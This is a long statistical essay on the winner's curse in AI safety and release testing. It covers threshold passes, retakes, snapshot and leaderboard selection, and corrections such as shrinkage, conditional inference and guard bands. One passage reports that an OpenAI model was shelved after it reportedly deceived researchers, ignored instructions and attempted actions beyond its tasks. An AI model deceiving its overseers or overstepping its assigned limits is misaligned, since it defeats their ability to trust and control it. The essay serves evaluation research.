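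Although Mythos 5.1 exceeded the cut-offs in both CB-2 tests, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic treats these tests as necessary but insufficient, and it relied heavily on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. Two of three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. Experts reported that the model offered few original ideas, was overconfident in its plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

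The same outside reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they object that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check. The three chemists' ratings range from 0 to "knowledgeable expert", so replacing one chemist could change the average considerably.

Small samples don't always favour clearance, though. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the two plant specialists from those of the three generalists. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model largely makes up for missing expertise. Failing to find a difference therefore counted against the model, but five teams are too few to be confident that there was no difference.

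Anthropic assessed later models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In one exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

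Expert judgment matters more as models become too capable for the tests to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that public biology benchmarks saturate quickly. Anthropic did not run its automated AI-research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. METR (2026), which evaluates models before release, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR (2026) was also uncertain about Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

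Applying a numerical threshold still takes judgment when the measurement is imprecise. For automated AI research, Anthropic looks for signs that include a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and he disputes Anthropic's decision that the threshold had not been crossed. METR's estimate and Anthropic's internal measures may not measure quite the same thing, but an estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty can't show that the true figure is below 2.

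Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. If a model clears only because the threshold changed, its measured capability is the same as before, so this is not a case of the winner's curse.

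### Acting before the threshold

Some companies and government testers allow for error by acting before a model clearly crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes moving models that look close to the threshold from benchmarks to more demanding tests, such as having novices simulate part of an attack with and without the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises placing less confidence in a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as the model's results approach the threshold.

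Anthropic does something similar. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so it applies the CB-1 protections anyway. It also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models, although it had cleared both of CB-2. These choices reduce the harm from a false clearance. But *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an online essay, objects that the company can choose whether to add such safeguards. It argues that ethical limits on testing bias results towards "not crossed", and proposes required responses at warning levels below the main threshold. How large a margin to add is a question for the design of the acceptance rule.

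Repeated testing can help too. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. In the 50-trial example, requiring a model to pass two independent tests would let through 0.7% of the dangerous models instead of 8.3%, but the share of acceptable models that pass would also fall from 91% to 83%. Requiring a model to pass only one of the two tests would let through more of the acceptable models, but also 16% of the dangerous ones. Neither rule corrects an elicitation failure that recurs in both tests.

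*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, recommends dividing effort between tests for capabilities near the current estimate of what models can do and tests for much more severe capabilities. Tests for the nearer capabilities track steady progress, and tests for the severe ones limit how long a sudden jump could go unnoticed.

### One model tested once

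Scores that pass a threshold are too favourable on average even when there is only one candidate, as the first section explained. A developer therefore can't rule out the winner's curse on the grounds that it tested one model once and did not pick the lowest score from a large group.

The harder question is how likely it is that a particular cleared model is one of the dangerous ones. The test can't answer this alone. In the example, clearance divides the odds of danger by 11, so the answer depends on the odds beforehand:

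| Share of candidates that are dangerous | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% |

The objection is therefore strongest for a small model that is much less capable than others already known to be harmless, because a low score for such a model is probably accurate. A developer testing its most capable model yet, after the previous one came close to the threshold, has much less reason to trust the same score. It can avoid the winner's curse by combining the result with a realistic prior, as the Bayesian objection in the first section holds. But it has little data for estimating that prior, since each new generation of models differs from the last.

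Regulators and the public also have many models to consider. If ten dangerous models, from any number of developers, each take the 50-trial test once, the chance that the test clears at least one is 58%. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* adds that competition can leave developers without the testing resources they need, or stop them from acting on good estimates.

A single model may also face many thresholds. Suppose a developer tests it for ten dangerous capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each one. If the model succeeds at exactly the threshold rate on all ten and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simplest correction would divide the 5% by ten. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the developer would then need 528 trials without a success for each capability, instead of 299.

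## Release tests that a developer can retake

The calculations so far mostly let each model take a release test once. In practice, a developer whose model fails can change it and test again, or test several versions and release one that passes. If each try has a probability p of passing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in m tries is

1 − (1 − p)^m

In the first section's worked example, the threshold is 90 and the test error has a standard deviation of 5. A model whose true score is 85 needs an error above 5 points to pass, which happens in about 16% of tries. In five tries, it has about a 58% chance of passing at least once.

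| True value | One try | Up to two tries | Up to five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 85 | 16% | 29% | 58% |
| 90 | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 95 | 84% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Retakes also help models that should pass. A model with a true score of 95 fails its first test 16% of the time, and a second try corrects most of those failures. But most candidates in the pool are well below 90, so extra tries mainly allow more of the weaker ones to pass.

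If every candidate in the pool gets up to five tries, 24% pass, compared with 7.9% when each gets one. The average true value of those that pass falls from 86.6 to 85.3, and the share with a true value of 90 or above falls from 18% to 9%. But their passing scores average 92.9, almost the same as the 93.2 for models that had only one try, so someone who sees only the passing score can't tell how many failures came before it.

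### Recurring errors and real improvement

Tries are rarely independent. If the developer reuses the same prompts and the same grader, part of the error recurs each time. For a model truly at 85, the chance of passing within five tries depends on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one pass in five tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
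| 1 | 16% |

When errors are highly correlated across attempts, retakes are less useful to a weak model, but a repeated pass is also less reassuring. If the recurring part of the error adds 5 points to the score of a model truly at 85, that model passes half the time, the same rate as a model truly at 90 with no recurring error.

Real improvement also raises the chance of passing. Suppose the developer's first version has a true value of 85 and each new version is one point better, so the fifth is at 89. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 82%. The first version to pass has an average true value of 86.9, so the developer has made progress, but every one of these passes is a false acceptance. The developer stops at the first pass, which tends to come before the model is good enough.

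A failure followed by a pass also makes any improvement look larger than it is. If two versions both have a true score of 85, and the first fails while the second passes, their measured scores average 83.6 and 92.6, an apparent gain of 9 points. If the second version's true score is 90, the apparent gain averages 10.4 points. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence that the model improved. The pass itself is better evidence, because a version at 90 is about three times as likely to pass as one at 85.

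### Choosing among snapshots

A developer can also save several snapshots of a model during training, test them all and release the one with the best score. Snapshots from the same training run may be nearly equal in quality, which makes the test much less reliable for choosing between them.

Suppose ten snapshots have true values that average 85 with a standard deviation of 1, and the test error still has a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is then 1/26, compared with one half for the original pool. The highest of the ten scores averages 92.8, almost 8 points above the mean, but the true value of that snapshot averages only 0.3 points above the mean. The chance that at least one of the ten scores above 90 is 83%.

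These figures assume independent errors. If the snapshots answer the same prompts and half of the error variance is shared, the average overstatement falls from 7.5 points to 5.2, because a shared error doesn't affect which snapshot wins. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) analyse this case of several models and one shared test in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. They show that, when all the models are equally good, the number of extra answers the winner gets right by luck grows only with the square root of the number of test items. So a test four times as long doubles the number of extra correct answers but halves the overstatement in percentage points.

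A developer that tests several snapshots can also use all the scores as evidence instead of picking the highest. Anthropic does this when it considers the trend across versions.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of such a choice involves a test of capability rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test several private variants and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Variants on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

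Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same, to see how much a second entry could help. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a confidence interval of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. If 27 equally good variants had errors of this size, the highest-scoring one would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants may have differed in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead would have been real.

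Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but they inconsistently report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

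Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants the chosen one had beaten, though companies could still choose their best.

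### Estimating what a search will deliver

Publishing the failures still leaves the question of how good the chosen version is. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search over prompts or programs has reused its test items. It works as follows:

1. When the search ends, freeze the shortlist of candidates it has produced.
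2. Take a pool of test items that the search did not use, and split it in half at random.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores, and use the other half to measure the weighted average performance.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

The method computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items many times and calculating how much the estimate would move, without rerunning the search. The theory requires independent test items, a fixed shortlist and candidate weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it does not cover a rule that picks the top scorer. In simulations with two candidates of similar quality, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

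Another simulation shows how trying more candidates for one system than for another distorts a comparison between them. Every candidate had a true accuracy of about 59.6%, and the test had 500 items. The first system's reported score was the best of 3 candidates, and the second's was the best of between 3 and 50.

| Candidates tried by the second system | Overstatement of its best score (points) | How often it appeared to be the better system |
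|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

SIREN's estimates were wrong by at most 0.3 points on average. It also never declared a winner, but declaring one required two confidence intervals that didn't overlap, a much stricter rule than comparing two scores.

The results with real models are less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions, with two search methods and four budgets. The best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. The weighting used in these experiments gives a candidate that scores 10 percentage points higher only about 11% more weight, so the reference value is close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who releases the best candidate should expect to beat that average, so most of the gap is not a winner's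 curse.

When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The shortlists had only 6 or 10 candidates, and the evaluation pools had more than 1,100 items that the search had not used. Under those conditions, a developer could quote the winner's score with little distortion. The distortion can be larger when the search is wider and the test smaller, as in the simulation with 50 equal candidates and 500 items.

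The main limitation for release tests is the frozen shortlist. A developer who fails a test, studies the failures and trains a new version is still searching, and each result influences what the developer tries next. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches of this kind to future work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model failed a safety test and the company then released a later version. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

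OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

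OpenAI has published the names of many of its alignment tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model before GPT-6.1, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about coding work, and behaves honestly when its search tool is broken. It also lists a simulation based on the company's internal coding traffic. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

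OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a sequence of precautions: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections at public release.

In its account of developing Astra, OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did this before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so a stricter threshold may have contributed to that decision. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't include the model's score or the threshold. A pass means more if the threshold stayed the same or rose between the two versions than if it fell.

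OpenAI gave up a planned launch because a model failed, which is how an acceptance gate should work. The later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be much better behaved, and none of this implies that it passed by luck. By the arithmetic above, a pass after a failure is some evidence of improvement. That evidence is weaker if OpenAI tested many versions after the failure, and stronger if it tested only GPT-6.2 Astra.

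### Telling improvement from selection

To judge how much of a later pass is due to improvement, an outsider would need to know the scores of every version the developer tested, including those that failed, and whether the tests, graders and thresholds stayed the same.

The developer's changes between versions also matter. Real improvement is more plausible if the developer tried to fix the cause of a failure than if it only retrained the model from a new random start. Training on prompts like those the model failed is less reassuring, because it can raise the test score without making the model safer.

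The most direct check is to run both the shelved version and the released one on prompts that neither the developer nor the model has seen. These results play no part in choosing the version, so the difference between the two scores is free of the winner's curse. In the worked example, 64 prompts per version would be too few, because the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. With 1,024 prompts per version, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points, low enough to tell a 5-point improvement from none in most cases.

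Outside assessors could run such a comparison. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate the alignment of its models, along with its safeguards and monitoring. To make the comparison, they would need access to both the shelved and the released model, and would have to withhold their prompts from the developer until it had chosen which version to release.

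## Correcting the score of an accepted item

A gate only accepts or rejects an item, but people who use an accepted item usually want to know how good it is. Suppose a model from the pool in the worked example passed the threshold of 90 with a score of 93. The pool's true values average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test error also has a standard deviation of 5. The three main ways to estimate the model's true value are shrinkage, which uses the scores of comparable models; conditional inference, which uses the fact that the model passed; and a fresh test, which uses new prompts.

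### Shrinkage towards comparable models

Before the test, the best description of the model's true value is the pool's distribution, a normal curve with mean μ and variance var(T). The score s adds a second normal curve, centred on s with variance var(E). Multiplying the two gives another normal curve, whose mean weights each source by one over its variance:

(μ/var(T) + s/var(E)) / (1/var(T) + 1/var(E)) = μ + r × (s − μ)

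Given the observed score, the true value has variance r × var(E). For a score of 93, its mean is 80 + 0.5 × 13 = 86.5 and its standard deviation is √12.5, or about 3.5 points. The true value has a 95% chance of being between 79.6 and 93.4, and a 16% chance of being 90 or above.

The developer has to estimate r, for example by testing many models twice on separate sets of prompts. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the correlation between the scores across these models equals r. The retest has to include rejected models. The first scores of accepted models all lie in a narrow band above 90, so among those models alone the correlation would be 0.22 instead of 0.5.

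The second way to estimate r needs only one score per model. The scores in the example have a variance of 50. For a test of n pass-or-fail prompts, chance contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is 25 squared percentage points for 64 prompts and a success rate of 80%. The other 25 must come from differences between models, so r is again one half. This method counts a grader's recurring preferences as part of the true value, and so does the first method if both tests use the same grader. This makes the estimate of r too high and the correction too small.

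The method also needs enough comparable models. With 100, the estimate of r will usually fall between 0.33 and 0.61, which puts the corrected score between 84.2 and 88.0. With ten, the estimate can range from 0 to 0.76, and the corrected score from 80 to 89.9. These ranges ignore the error in the group's average. In about one in eight groups of ten, the scores vary less than we would expect from test error alone. The estimate of r is then zero, and every model's corrected score is the group's average.

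A large group doesn't help if the model doesn't belong in it. If the model belongs to a new generation that averages 88, its expected true value is 90.5. A developer who shrinks its score towards the old average of 80 will underrate it by 4 points.

### Tweedie's formula

Ordinary shrinkage assumes that true values follow a normal distribution. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a formula that drops this assumption, which Robbins first reported in 1956:

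mean true value at score s = s + var(E) × (slope of log f at s)

Here f is the density of scores across the whole pool, including rejected models. The errors must be normal with a known variance, but the true values can have any distribution.

The density f(s) is the average height of the error curve at s − t, taken over the true values t in the pool. As s increases, each height changes at a rate of (t − s)/var(E) times its current value. The slope of log f is therefore the average of (t − s)/var(E) among models that score s, and rearranging gives the formula.

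In the normal pool, the slope of log f at 93 is −13/50. Multiplying by 25 gives a correction of −6.5 points, so the result is again 86.5. If instead 90% of the pool has a true value of 78.3 and the other 10% has a true value of 95, the pool's average and reliability are unchanged, so ordinary shrinkage still gives 86.5. But a model that scores 93 now has an 88% chance of having a true value of 95, and Tweedie's formula gives 93.1.

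The slope of log f is difficult to estimate among the highest scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which covers genetic studies, describes a method that begins by dividing the range of scores into bins of equal width. Geneticists have effect estimates for very large numbers of gene variants, but a developer with 30 models would have two or three scores above 90, too few to measure a slope.

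Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, tested how shrinkage performs when it assumes the wrong distribution. They simulated choosing the neighbourhoods with the best estimated prospects for poor children in the 50 largest US commuting zones. They applied shrinkage with a normal distribution, which fitted the real data imperfectly. The resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. Coverage was lower on average where the normal distribution fitted worse.

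### Conditional inference

Conditional inference needs no comparison group. It treats the score as a draw from the scores that pass. For a model with true value t, error standard deviation σ and a score s above the threshold c, the likelihood is

φ((s − t)/σ) / (σ × [1 − Φ((c − t)/σ)])

The expression in square brackets is the model's chance of passing. This chance is small when the true value t is low, so dividing by it makes low values of t more plausible than they would be without selection.

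For a score of 93, the likelihood is highest at t = 86.7, where passing scores average 93. Andrews and colleagues prefer a median-unbiased estimate, which here is 88.9, the t at which half of all passing scores exceed 93. Among models that pass, this estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever their true value.

The guarantee is strong, but scores near the threshold give extremely uncertain results:

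| Score | Shrinkage estimate | Conditional estimate | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 85.5 | 74.5 | Below 0 to 98 |
| 93 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 62 to 102 |
| 95 | 87.5 | 93.4 | 75 to 105 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 99.8 | 88 to 110 |

(Some intervals extend beyond the possible range because the example ignores the limits of a percentage scale.)

If a model far below the threshold passes, it does so by a very small margin. Passing scores would average 90.5 for a model with a true value of 40 and 90.8 for a model with a true value of 60, so a score of 91 can't be used to distinguish between them. The developer knows that the pool contains hardly any models as bad as 60, but the conditional method doesn't use that information.

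Andrews and colleagues developed the conditional method for cases where the best of several options is selected, so the runner-up's score acts as the threshold. When the top two scores are close, the conditional interval can be very long. Their hybrid method limits its length by first building intervals wide enough to contain all the options' true values at once 99.5% of the time, then applying the conditional method within the winner's interval. The final interval contains the winner's true value about 95% of the time on average over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each winner separately.

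The neighbourhood analysis compares the chosen areas with the areas where families with housing vouchers already lived. Its figures are averages over the 50 zones, measured in percentile points of children's later income.

| Method | Estimated advantage | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

At a gate with a fixed threshold, the hybrid method would guarantee coverage across all tests, including those the model fails, even though the developer reports only passes. For a single model in the worked example, the first step gives an interval of 14 points either side of the score. If a model with a true value of 70 passed, its interval would always start at 76 or higher and so miss the true value. A developer who wants the right coverage among passing models needs the full conditional interval, even though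 it is long.

Correction doesn't always change the result much. JOBSTART, a US trial of job training for school dropouts, found little effect on earnings at 12 of its 13 sites, but a gain of over $6,500 per person at a centre in San Jose. When the government tried to copy that programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Both the conditional and the hybrid methods changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because its lead over the runner-up was so large. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failed replication, even though the best site's estimate was usually too high in simulations based on the trial.

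Shrinkage would have given a very different answer. By their calculation, only a little over a quarter of the variance in the sites' estimates reflected real differences. A single shrinkage factor based on that share would remove nearly three quarters of San Jose's lead over the average site. Thirteen sites are too few to tell with much confidence whether San Jose was a true exception or that factor is about right.

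### A fresh test

The developer can also test the accepted model again on new prompts. The second score is T + E₂, where E₂ is a new error. Acceptance depended only on the first score, so if E₂ is independent of the first error, it still averages zero among accepted models with any given true value. The second score is then unbiased without any assumption about the pool.

Retesting requires many new prompts. An estimate from another 64 has a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the shrinkage estimate. Matching the shrinkage estimate takes about 128 new prompts, and a 95% interval of 3 points either side takes about 680. The 64-item audit of self-improving agents had the same limitation.

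Averaging the two scores only partly corrects the bias, even though it uses all the data. Accepted models average 93.2 on the first test and 86.6 on the second, so their combined average is 89.9, which is still 3.3 points too high. Making the second test larger reduces this remaining bias but does not remove it.

If the developer trusts the pool's distribution, one sound way to use both scores is to treat the pool's average as a third measurement. Suppose the first score is 93, the second is 86, and the pool's average is 80. All three have the same variance in this example, so the estimate is their simple average, (80 + 93 + 86)/3 = 86.3.

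Without a pool, the developer can start from the average of the two scores, m, and subtract the expected effect of selection:

m − (σ/√2) × h((c − m)/(σ/√2))

where h is the function from the first section. This works because, once m is fixed, the split between the two scores no longer depends on the true value. The formula gives the expected second score for that m, given that the first score passed. Here m is 89.5 and the estimate is 86.4.

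The second score also becomes biased upward if the developer selects on it. If accepted models must score at least 90 again, 29% of them pass. Those that pass have an average second score of 94.0 and an average true value of 89.3, so their second scores are 4.7 points too high on average.

### The best correction depends on the goal

The table compares the estimates for all accepted models in the worked example. As before, the typical error is the root-mean-square error.

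| Estimate | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| First score alone | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| First score after shrinkage | 0 | 3.5 |
| New 64-prompt test alone | 0 | 5.0 |
| Plain average of both scores | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Average of both, less the selection effect | 0 | 4.5 |
| Both scores and the pool's average | 0 | 2.9 |

The plain average is biased, but it is typically closer to the truth than the new test alone. Even if the developer wrongly believes that the pool averages 85, as in the first section, shrinkage has a typical error of 4.3 points, still less than that of a new 64-prompt test. For a public claim about safety, though, a known tendency to overstate may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

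Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compare corrections for someone who runs an experiment and picks the best-looking option. They distinguish three quantities:

- The selective winner's curse is the reported value minus the chosen option's true value.
- The global winner's curse is the reported value minus the best option's true value.
- Regret is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value.

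The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. Suppose two models have true values of 85 and 90, and the developer picks the weaker one, which scored 94. The selective curse is 9 points (94 − 85), the global curse is 4 (94 − 90) and the regret is 5 (90 − 85). A correction that makes the reported value right on average for the chosen model therefore makes it too low on average for the best model, unless the developer always picks the best.

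Correcting the winner's score afterwards can't reduce regret, and some corrections increase it. Sample splitting does so because half the data is held back to measure the winner, which leaves only the other half for choosing. With 64 prompts per model, a developer choosing between models at 85 and 90 picks the wrong one 24% of the time, for an average regret of 1.2 points. Choosing with only half the prompts raises these to 31% and 1.5 points. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by $514, more than a quarter.

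Berman and colleagues judged each method by its bias, squared error and interval coverage for both kinds of curse, and by regret. No method was best on all seven measures in every setting. When one option was far better than the other, the uncorrected score did best, because the right option nearly always won and its score needed little correction. When the options were close, cross-fitting had the least bias. It splits the data in half, chooses an option using each half, measures that option on the other half, and averages the two results. The two halves can lead to different choices, and then the average doesn't estimate the score of either option.

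Another simulation copied the conditions of a commercial platform for testing website designs, with 2 to 10 designs, 5,700 visitors and no effect for 82% of the designs. With few designs, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest squared error. As the number of designs grew, bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by resampling the data, came to have lower squared error than shrinkage. Choosing a design by its uncorrected score on all the data gave the least regret throughout.

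To calculate confidence intervals, Berman and colleagues propose a version of empirical likelihood, a method that doesn't assume normally distributed data. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Many safety tests have yes-or-no outcomes, and with small samples of such outcomes, intervals from sample splitting and from the hybrid method contained the true value too rarely.

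A developer can use all the scores to decide which model to release, and then use a fresh test or a well-founded shrinkage estimate to report how safe that model is.

### When new data repeat the old error

A fresh sample removes the winner's curse only if its errors are independent of those that helped the item pass. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies a setting where the errors are often not independent. An organisation trains a model to predict how each person would do under each possible decision, picks the decisions with the best predictions, and then uses predictions to estimate the benefit. Nobody observes what would have happened under the new decisions. Of 55 papers with such a design in the journal *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefit from a model, and 35 used the same model that chose the decisions.

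Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 US locations. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them, so no assignment could raise the overall employment rate when every location was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. When they used gradient-boosted trees both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it, the predicted employment gain was around 60%, all of it false. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains.

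The researchers then evaluated the same assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data. The false gain shrank but remained large for boosted trees, nearly disappeared for another kind of model, and did not shrink at all for the third. Resampling reuses the same people, so this was not a true split, and the evidence that splitting can fail comes from theory.

In the simplest example, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose up to, say, 90% of the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin, which follows the true curve fairly closely at most doses. The line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the maximum dose and predicts 95% of the best possible benefit, but the real benefit at that dose is zero. Splitting the data doesn't correct the prediction, because each half produces the same line.

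More flexible models can have the same problem. To avoid fitting noise, they pull their estimates towards simple patterns where data are scarce, so a second model of the same kind has the same error there. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can persist even when the models that choose and evaluate are trained on separate samples and are accurate, stable and capable of representing the truth. Splitting the data does work when the estimates are unbiased, as with the average score on a random sample of new prompts.

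The published gains from refugee matching may still be real. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the real data from an earlier study led by Bansak. The simplest check counts only refugees who had, by chance, gone where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those in rarely used locations. It gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%, compared with the prediction model's 13.2. Two checks that combined predictions with real outcomes gave 9.6 and 10.8. The researchers found no sign of a winner's curse and suggest that their models may have underestimated the differences between locations. However, the 95% intervals for two of the three checks included zero, so the true gain could be much smaller.

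A safety test on new prompts measures what the model does, but a language model often grades the answers. Suppose that half of the error variance in the worked example comes from one grader's preferences, which recur on every prompt set. Retesting the accepted models with new prompts and the same grader would give an average score of 89.9, although their true values average 86.6. Half of the original overstatement would remain, however many new prompts the developer used. The correlation between the two tests would be 0.75, so a developer who used it as the reliability would correct a score of 93 to 89.8 instead of 86.5. To expose this error, the developer needs a different kind of grader, such as people who check a random sample of the answers.

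## Designing the acceptance rule to limit false acceptances

By correcting a score, the developer can estimate how good an accepted item is, but the item is already in use. To accept fewer bad items, the developer has to change the acceptance rule.

### A margin above the standard

The simplest change is to set the threshold above the standard. Suppose the standard is a true value of L, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that a model with score s meets it. In the distribution that shrinkage gives for the true value, the lower 5% point has to be at least L, which gives

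s ≥ μ + (L − μ + 1.645 × √r × SD(E)) / r

In the worked example, a standard of 90 requires a score of 111.6, which no model can reach. Even a perfect score leaves a 50% chance that the true value is below 90. With 1,024 prompts instead of 64, the test error falls to 1.25 points, r rises to 0.94, and the required score drops to 92.7.

Manufacturers have the same problem when they check parts with imperfect instruments. They set the acceptance limit inside the specification limit and call the gap a guard band. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published the international guidance, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, in 2012. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, so a part exactly at the specification limit passes about 2% of the time.

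A developer can set this kind of guard band without knowing anything about the pool, but it limits only the chance that a particular bad item passes. To hold that chance to 5% in the worked example, the developer would set the threshold at 90 + 1.645 × 5 = 98.2. However, 48% of the models that pass would have true values below 90, because the pool contains many more models below 90 than above it.

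The table shows what happens to 10,000 candidates, of which about 228 are truly at 90 or above.

| Rule | Accepted | Accepted but below 90 | Good models accepted, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts, threshold 90 | 786 | 641 | 145 |
| 64 prompts, threshold 98.2 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 1,024 prompts, threshold 92.7 | 67 | 1 | 66 |

With the short test, the guard band prevents 617 false acceptances but rejects another 119 good models. The longer test has almost no false acceptances and accepts more than twice as many good models as the guard band does. It still rejects most good models because many are only slightly above 90, and a rule that requires 95% confidence can't accept those.

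### How large a gain to require

When a gate decides whether to keep a change, the natural standard is zero: the change should help. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measured gain g adds an independent error with standard deviation e. By shrinkage, the expected true effect of a change is

(μ × e² + g × s²) / (s² + e²)

This is positive only if

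g > −μ × e² / s²

This Bayes threshold gives the highest expected result for a single decision, provided that gains and losses of the same size matter equally. If changes have no effect on average (μ = 0), the rule accepts any measured gain. If changes help on average, it also accepts some that appear slightly harmful.

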